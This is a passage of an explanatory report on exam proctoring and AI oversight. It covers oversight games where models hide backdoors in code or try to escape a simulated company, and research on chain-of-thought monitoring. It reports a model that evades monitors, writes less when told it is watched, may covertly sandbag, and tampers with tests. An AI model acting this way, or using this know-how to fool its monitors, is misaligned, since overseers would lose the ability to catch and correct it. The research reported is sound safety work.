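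The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A camera may deter students who would otherwise open a textbook but not those with a well-hidden helper. However, deterrence depends on how hard students think it is to cheat undetected, so an effect measured in 2018 could be much smaller now that companies advertise invisible assistants. The close match between online and test-centre scores, published in 2017, is also weak evidence about remote exams today.

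### What violation records count

Testing bodies and universities sometimes publish how many violations they find, but the actual amount of cheating is higher by an unknown factor. If 10% of candidates cheat and the proctor catches one in twenty of them, the recorded rate is 0.5%. If that rate doubles, cheating may have doubled, or the proctor may have become twice as good at catching it. If it falls, candidates may have become more honest or switched to tools that are harder to detect.

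The need for proof lowers the numbers further. In 2020–21, exam boards at Groningen upheld 475 of 811 suspected cases, or 59%, according to UKrant. In the other 336 cases, some students were presumably innocent, while others may have cheated without leaving enough evidence. One lecturer didn't report any of the cases he encountered because he couldn't prove them, so the 811 leaves out some suspected cases.

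The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) for American law schools, has released a more useful comparison. It can put a score on hold while it investigates possible misconduct. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, writes that about 40% of candidates tested remotely but that they accounted for most of the holds. A remote candidate was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as a test-centre candidate to have a score held. This is consistent with more cheating at home, but a hold reflects only a suspicion, and remote sessions may produce more false alarms.

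### Costs for honest candidates

Remote proctoring requires access to a candidate's computer and home. In 2021, security researchers found a flaw in Proctorio that could have let criminals record through a student's webcam and get into email and payment accounts. Ad Valvas reports that the company fixed it within a week. In 2022, a U.S. federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by having him scan his bedroom before a test.

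Dutch students were less successful. In June 2021 an appeal court allowed the University of Amsterdam to keep using Proctorio because the university could not bring large numbers of students on site during the pandemic. That reasoning gives little support to remote proctoring in normal times, when a university can open an exam hall. The neighbouring Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences now allows remote proctoring only for students whose programme requires them to study abroad, according to its *Online Proctoring*.

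Errors may also be more common for some groups of students than for others. In 2022 Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville found that a different proctoring program flagged students with darker skin more often than others. The same year Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Proctorio had repeatedly failed to recognise her face. The institute ruled in 2023 that the evidence did not establish discrimination, though it criticised the university's handling of her complaint.

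Disabled candidates face a similar risk because software that measures departures from the group average is likely to give higher suspicion scores to someone who has a tic or reads questions aloud. A reviewer can dismiss such a flag only if they know about the disability, so the candidate may have to disclose it to explain the recording.

### Why testing bodies returned to test centres

ACCA has made one of the largest moves away from remote exams. Since March 2026 it has held its main exam sessions in test centres, except in countries where it has none. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* cites concern about security "as technology evolves", without mentioning AI. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than safeguards could improve, and that "people who want to do bad things are probably working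 at a quicker pace". City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA had concluded that AI tools made online tests too difficult to police.

ACCA's explanation contains no figures on cheating. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* reports that some students planned to check the pass rates after the change. The rates might have dropped if many remote candidates had been passing by cheating, but they hardly moved. In taxation, 53% passed in March 2026, according to OpenTuition's *ACCA March 2026 Exam results*, compared with 55% in March 2025, as The Accountant reported, and 53% in March 2024. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the rate for financial reporting fell from 52% to 50%, and the rate for performance management stayed at 45%.

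This doesn't refute ACCA, because most candidates already used test centres. ACCA's *March 2024 exam results* list 2,243 of 33,403 on-demand exams as remote, or 6.7%. If the share was similar in the main sessions and cheating had raised the remote pass rate by 20 percentage points, ending the cheating would lower the overall rate by 1.3 points. Pass rates ordinarily vary by that much between sessions. Comparing the earlier pass rates of remote and test-centre candidates would be more informative, although the two groups might also differ in ability.

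LSAC's reasons had less to do with AI. It kept a remote option in 2023 because candidates wanted one, according to LSAC's *The LSAT, Your Way*. Two years later it suspended online testing in mainland China. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky blamed increasingly aggressive businesses that claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test. In August 2026 LSAC required almost everyone else to use a test centre. Krinsky's announcement of that change gives security, fewer technical problems and fewer score holds as reasons, but not AI.

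A test centre would stop only some of these businesses' methods. Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* quotes Steve Addicott of Caveon, a test-security company, who says that cheating rings sometimes take control of a candidate's computer and answer the questions remotely. That should be much harder on a test centre's own machine. But he also says that they photograph questions with hidden cameras at both online and in-person exams. Krinsky herself writes that testing in centres is "not a panacea", and Brand has made the same point, citing formulas written on arms and notes hidden in socks, according to The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*.

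Some employers have made the same change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco and McKinsey were also bringing back face-to-face meetings. Employers have published little evidence of how many candidates use hidden assistants, so their decisions don't show how common the practice is. But employers need such evidence less than universities do, because they can reject a candidate on suspicion alone, and one in-person interview takes little effort compared with the years they may employ someone.

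The return to test centres burdens different people, including those who live far from one. In online comments reported by PQ magazine, one ACCA student complained that each exam would mean a 280-mile round trip, and others pointed out that Devon and Cornwall had no centre. LSAC makes exceptions for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, and for those with medical needs that a centre can't meet, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. A person watches these remote candidates live, under heightened security. The exceptions protect access but leave a small remote route that determined cheaters may try to use.

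### Changing the conditions of the test

Coursework is a harder problem than a remote exam because students do most of it unsupervised over days or weeks. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a study by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), with Advance HE, concluded that students could frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge that the work was meant to test. It also found that universities usually can't tell whether a student has followed their AI policy. The study recommends secure assessment, such as closed-book exams and presentations in controlled settings, as often the most effective approach. Times Higher Education, reporting on the accompanying guidance in *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026), says the regulator is urging universities to consider a return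 to in-person exams.

The study didn't measure how common cheating is. A survey quoted in *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) found that 94% of students used generative AI when completing assessed work, but many universities allow some uses. The case for secure assessment doesn't depend on knowing the exact amount of cheating, because if a student can finish an assignment with AI and nobody can tell, the grade is unreliable even if most students are honest.

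Across these cases, defenders seem to have gained more by changing the conditions of the test than by improving detection. At Twente, half of the cheaters could not have been exposed by any adjustment of the software, because it did not measure the relevant evidence. An exam hall with supplied computers removes hidden windows, altered software and unseen helpers, including versions that nobody has invented yet, whereas a remote proctor has to learn to recognise each one. This argument rests more on reasoning about what candidates can do than on measurement, since neither ACCA nor LSAC has shown how much cheating its move prevented.

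Changing the conditions of a test can also make it worse. VoxWeb's *The dilemma of online assessments* describes a Dutch law faculty that avoided proctoring software during the pandemic by redesigning its online exams. The faculty stopped students from returning to earlier questions and removed questions whose answers were easy to look up. The lecturer responsible admitted that this lowered the quality of some first-year exams. The redesign would also protect much less against cheating now that chatbots can answer questions that require reasoning. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Exam halls and extra staff also cost money, and McVitty (2026) notes in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that most universities have little to invest in getting their response to AI right.

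Evaders can adapt to exam halls too. Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, warned exam boards in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that wearable devices are becoming more sophisticated and increasingly include AI. By summer 2027, it expects boards to have trained invigilators and other relevant staff to spot these devices, but it says boards can't rely on invigilators alone. Ofqual also says it will propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and English, school-leaving qualifications in which students write long pieces without supervision.

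## Models of oversight when the overseer is weaker

Oversight here means checking what an AI system does or writes closely enough to catch errors and misbehaviour. An exam proctor doesn't need to know the subject better than the candidate, but it helps if the proctor can follow the work. The people and older models that check an AI system may not be able to follow its work, because developers want systems that outperform their overseers. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the overseer and the system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

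Most proposed solutions give the weaker overseer help from AI, for example by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. The evidence therefore comes from theory and experiments.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader. They had up to 14 language models play each other in both roles, and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the evader's rating is higher by some gap, the overseer wins with probability

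1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

| Evader's lead in rating | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at one game, so to make forecasts, Engels and colleagues also needed to know how that skill depends on general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose a curve that is flat at first, where models are too weak to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once models play as well as possible.

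They tested the curve on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must move to a number from 17 to 20. The same is true of 11, 6 and 1. Once a model has worked this out, extra intelligence gives it no further advantage. The results roughly followed the predicted curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

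The slope of the middle part strongly affects how often the overseer wins. Suppose two models of equal general ability are evenly matched at a game, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill at it. An overseer that is 400 points weaker in general ability is then 200 points weaker at the game, and it wins 24% of the time instead of the 9% it would win with a slope of one.

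### Four games and their success rates

Engels and colleagues then fitted such curves to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the evader hides a malicious function in a working program, and the overseer inspects the code.
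- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the results.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Evader's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
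| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are extrapolated from tests of models that were no more than 274 points apart and date from early 2025 or before. The rates also assume that the overseer uses the optimal number of intermediate steps, which the next subsection explains. The Wargames figure is close to the 9% in the worked example only by coincidence, since the example used a gap in game rating.

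A judge in Debate who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other three games would almost never win. Debate therefore looks far safer than the other games, but the forecast is that a judge 400 points weaker would do little better than a coin toss, and so would gain almost nothing from the debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise a further doubt about Debate. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have done better simply because they already knew more of the answers.

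Wargames has the lowest rate even though stronger evaders were no better at escaping. The overseer succeeds at most 9.4% of the time, which means the evader starts at least 390 points ahead in the game itself, and the overseer's steady improvement doesn't make up for that lead.

In Backdoor Code, the evader's advantage came mostly from programming ability. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot than the working backdoors of weaker models. Once a model can write a working backdoor nearly every time, better programming should stop adding to the evader's advantage. The forecast doesn't account for this because it assumes that neither side reaches its upper plateau.

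For systems more than 400 points ahead, the predicted success rates generally fall further. Debate is again an apparent exception, but only because its rate levels off near 50%, about as good as a coin toss.

### Chains of overseers

An overseer facing a much stronger system could work up to it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The capability gap at each step is smaller than the full gap, but every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

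The table applies the formula to a target system 800 points above the first overseer in general ability. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both overseer and evader. In the middle column, the game favours oversight, giving an overseer a 400-point lead over an evader of equal general ability. In the last column, the overseer has no lead over such an evader.

| Steps | Success if the game favours the overseer by 400 points | Success if the game favours neither side |
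|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer, and even then too many steps make oversight worse. When the game favours neither side, the weaker overseer is more likely to lose than win at each step, and every added step is another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. They also show that in games very favourable to the overseer, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of general ability.

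In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of oversight steps grows with the gap between overseer and evader. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range. Beyond that range, a single step is best because the evader's skill has overtaken the overseer's.

The experiments tested only single steps, so the results for chains are calculations. Multiplying the chances for each step assumes that failures are independent, but a model that slipped past its overseer might help the next one do the same. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses one game can be trusted to oversee others, though one game is weak evidence of that.

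Repeating the process adds to the risk. If each chain had a 10% chance of permanent failure and a company ran one every six months, the chance of avoiding failure would fall below half after three and a half years.

### Experiments with weak judges

People who check a capable model's answers can end up less accurate than the model. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them consult a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the chatbot. They would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers, but then they would have caught none of its errors.

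In a second study, 106 paid freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online. They knew the answers were usually but not always right. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions on what to check, but the suggestions did not help (73% accuracy with them, 74% without). Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

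Debate does better when people start with a false belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. About half the human judges began with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. An overseer who is right 58% or even 65% of the time on questions with two possible answers is still a weak safeguard.

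The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This fits the prediction that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit, but ability isn't the whole explanation, because four other commercial models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, showed no significant change.

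Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried replacing debate with cooperation. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer. When cooperating, the two models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Two weak judge models were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation. With debate, they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing at random.

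The judge contributed little to the improvement. The two experts reached agreement on nearly every question, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better expert of each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the new method. The method's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges. The experiment shows that strong models can often resolve their disagreements correctly when they are trying to, but it isn't evidence that a weak judge can catch a strong model that is trying to deceive it.

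The relative strength of the two sides also seems to matter when an AI monitor watches an agent at work. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that agents whose reasoning was hidden tended to evade monitors more often the stronger they were relative to the monitor.

### An opponent that isn't always hostile

The forecasts assume an evader that tries to win every time, but a real system might misbehave rarely or never. If an overseer stops 9% of attempts and a system makes an attempt on one task in 100, misbehaviour gets through on about 0.9% of tasks, compared with 91% if the system tried on every task. This is less reassuring if a single success is enough to cause a disaster, because the chance of at least one success in 100 tasks is still about 60%.

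Oversight may also be easier to arrange with a system that cooperates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a person and an AI system who both make choices about oversight, and proves that minimal checking can be safe under certain conditions. An overseer can't take those conditions for granted when the system may be hostile.

The assumption can also be too optimistic. Engels and colleagues only told their models to act as adversaries, and models trained for the role might be much better at it. In Debate, two advanced models might also work together to fool the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. The cooperative method of Jiang and colleagues would be especially vulnerable to this, because its judge accepts nearly every answer the experts agree on and so would accept nearly any lie they agreed to tell. They acknowledge that their method assumes honest experts.

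### More than one kind of ability

A single scale of general ability doesn't show skills that an overseer can improve separately. If a developer trained a monitor specifically for its task and raised its game rating by 200 points, a gap of 400 would shrink to 200 and the monitor's success rate would rise from 9% to 24%, even if its general ability stayed the same.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides evidence that the gap in general ability between a judge and a stronger model is a poor guide to how much criticism helps the judge. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without criticism from a second copy of the stronger model. In two of the pairings, the stronger model's success rate on programming problems was about 9 percentage points higher than the judge's. Criticism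 improved the judge's score by 7 to 14 points in one of these pairings, depending on the prompt, but made no significant difference in the other.

Of the five pairings, criticism helped only in the three where the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This explanation is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. It suggests that a wider gap between critic and judge can sometimes help the overseer, if the stronger model is an honest critic.

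A single critique gave nearly all the benefit in those tests, and further rebuttals added nothing. Rebuttals may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn of debate nearly made up for a weaker judge.

### What each side can see

Chess players see the same board, so the difference in their ratings can predict the result. An overseer may see much less than the system it oversees, and then being more capable may not help it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that serves several customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. If a user asks for their delivery address and the assistant states a plausible one, nobody can tell from the conversation alone whose address it is.

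The total variation (TV) bound on AI text detectors applies here too, but TV now measures the distance between the records of safe and unsafe behaviour that the monitor sees. When TV is 0, no monitor can do better than guessing, even if it is far more capable than the system it monitors. The nine language models that Xu tested scored about 50% in that case. In another case, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type (a blood group given as an address, for instance), so TV was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% there, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Stronger models were not detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value was the right type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

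An overseer can also gather more evidence. The monitors averaged 90.0% when they were given a second run, in which the other customers' data had changed, and a rule for comparing it with the response. They scored 50.4% when asked to imagine the second run instead. So a weak monitor with the right evidence and instructions can outperform a strong one without them. A developer may also have other evidence, such as the system's internal computations.

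However, more evidence doesn't always help. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* describes a "less-is-more effect", in which monitors do better when some information is filtered out. In Xu's tests, comparing only the field the user asked about missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of harmless responses, because an AI system rarely words an answer the same way twice.

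## Measurements of how well frontier models can be monitored

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can miss the reason for them. If an AI agent makes a program pass its tests by tampering with the tests, the result may look like an honest fix. Most frontier models (the most capable ones available) now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought may reveal what the finished work doesn't. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a model that, given an impossible coding task, called the trick it was considering "arguably cheating".

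### Why hard reasoning appears in writing

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concludes that any long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the written text.

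The way companies train these models gives a second reason to expect reasoning that is useful for monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), training favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers and doesn't punish a model for what the reasoning contains, so it should put little pressure on the model to leave out an incriminating step.

Both arguments have limits. A model can do easy tasks without writing out its reasoning, and more tasks become easy as models improve. A model might also learn to write misleading reasoning. Researchers therefore track two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, which is how far a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to.

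### Scoring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of a model's behaviour from what it sees. To measure it, researchers need to know the right answer themselves. Guan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, published three kinds of test in December 2025 that provide one:

- In an intervention test, they change the model's input, for example by adding a hint to a question. If the model's answers change, the monitor should find evidence that the hint influenced them.
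- In a process test, they set a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. If the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to tell which route it took.
- In an outcome-property test, they can check some feature of the result directly. If an impossible coding task passes its tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

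The score, called g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly clears.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 5% | 0.76 |
| Very good | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |

This score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. But even when the score is high, most flags can be wrong if misbehaviour is rare, as with AI text detectors.

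Intervention tests use a more complicated version of the score, which can overstate detection. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs in which a model answers B from 40% to 80%, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 40% of the B answers. At least half of the B answers must be due to the hint. The formula counts every detection as falling in that half, which gives a detection rate of 80%. But the monitor might have flagged only B answers that the model would have given anyway, so the true rate could be zero. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives these upper and lower limits, and researchers at OpenAI published equivalent ones in October 2026. The limits are equal if the model never gives the target answer without the hint.

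### Reassuring results, December 2025 to March 2026

The first results from these tests were mostly encouraging. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 settings and found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw all three did best. However, monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

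OpenAI also looked for signs that training erodes monitorability. In two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though two runs are a small sample. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the early rise isn't universal and depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, but it used more computing power overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". A weak monitor watching a stronger agent also improved when it had more time to reason, and improved faster if it could read the agent's chain of thought. These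 gains could offset part of the capability gap between them.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the company's first large test of whether models can control their reasoning when told to. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 frontier models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

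Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that nobody knew why it was so low or whether it would stay low. OpenAI began reporting controllability in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In April it released data and code for its monitorability tests and added scores to the cards of several older models.

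### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the controllability study, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gave very different results. It reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests before the release.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
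| Controllability, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, separate test (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model solves with a 50% success rate. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

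OpenAI compared controllability at similar lengths because short reasoning is easier to control. Astra tends to write less than its predecessor Sol, so the gap in ordinary use is probably wider than in the first row. In one example, OpenAI asked all three models to alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning while solving a physics problem. All three got the right answer, but only Astra followed the instruction.

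The change in monitorability depended on what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that saw everything still did much better than those that saw only actions. The drop occurred mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, was sometimes empty, and often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. In two tests, one about medical questions and one about destructive actions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In those tests, the change in input shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them.

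The improvement for monitors that saw only actions is only partly encouraging. In two tests, Astra's answers acknowledged the influence of the added information more often than Sol's did. In another, Astra scored better because it concealed a forbidden action more clumsily than Sol did. OpenAI attributes the difference in two more tests to monitor errors on Sol's runs.

When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. A specialised monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to avoid the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that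 saw everything still caught them all.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But these counts leave out any misbehaviour the monitor missed. If it caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would have misbehaved at least as often. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting stored data without permission, since monitors that saw actions did well in the other tests. It is more plausible for misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake.

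Outside researchers may see less than OpenAI does. AISI could generally follow Astra's full reasoning, though it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than before. Ordinary customers receive only summaries, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyber tasks. AISI didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

### Deliberate underperformance

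A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example to appear less dangerous in a safety test. A monitor that sees only actions can't easily distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability, because the visible result is a wrong answer or weak code either way. The system card concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

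In November 2026 OpenAI published a notice of covert underperformance that people noticed but monitors mostly did not flag. This shows that the weakness described in the system card occurs in practice. However, a detection rate can't be calculated from one case, and the notice could not include any underperformance that both people and monitors missed.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, suggests checking whether a model's results are consistent with each other as another way to catch sandbagging. A model that failed an easy task after succeeding at harder ones of the same kind would look suspicious whatever its chain of thought contained. This check would work less well if the model underperformed consistently.

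### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes most of the drop to greater capability. The system card expresses fair confidence that training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and more confidence that changes in the model's architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. Controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Pachocki gives a broader account, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*:

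- Models now work in more complex settings, where reasoning mixes with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning.
- Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models more capable without written reasoning.

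Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also acknowledges that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is diminishing.

Critics accept that capability explains part of the drop but doubt that it explains all of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra's results are well outside the earlier trend. Based on Astra's general ability, it would have predicted a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but AISI measured about 31. It also notes that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March study found that such training reduced it. Critics also suspect that Astra's training data included discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

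Much of the debate concerned Astra's architecture. The news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs the same text through some of a model's layers several times. This lets the model do more computation before it writes anything, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must appear in writing. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

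Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He was replying to early reactions that assumed Astra did most of its reasoning out of sight. His reply answers that criticism, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, warned that the greater danger was that developers would extend the technique until chains of thought were of little use.

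Accidental pressure on the chain of thought is another possible cause. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and had concluded that this probably did not substantially harm monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI's investigation covered earlier models, so it is only indirect evidence about Astra.

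The two sides also disagree about how much monitoring still works. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model could write useful, innocent-looking notes and leave out their purpose. The objection is reasonable, because many harmful plans consist mostly of ordinary steps, but a monitor that also sees the model's actions would have a better chance of connecting those steps.

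If OpenAI is right about the cause, every developer that builds a more capable model should expect the same loss. That is worse than if the cause were a training mistake or a particular design choice, which would be easier to reverse.

### OpenAI's study of causes

In November 2026 the company reported a more systematic investigation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. It uses two stand-ins for monitorability, the ability to work without a chain of thought and controllability:

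| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text after pretraining | More ability without written reasoning |
| Some architectural changes | More ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Model-generated training data | Can raise controllability |

The study forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so.

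Other evidence also suggests that pretraining plays a role. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between how well base models predict text and how much the finished models can do without written reasoning. Since all developers try to improve text prediction, the finding suggests the problem isn't specific to OpenAI. The post calls on every frontier company to publish this correlation for its own models.

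The November study partly supports both sides of the Astra dispute. One factor it identifies as able to affect monitorability is better pretraining, which is a gain in capability, as OpenAI had argued. But it also identifies architecture and the choice of training data, which developers can change without giving up all progress. The study is about monitorability in general, so it doesn't settle how much each factor contributed in Astra's case.

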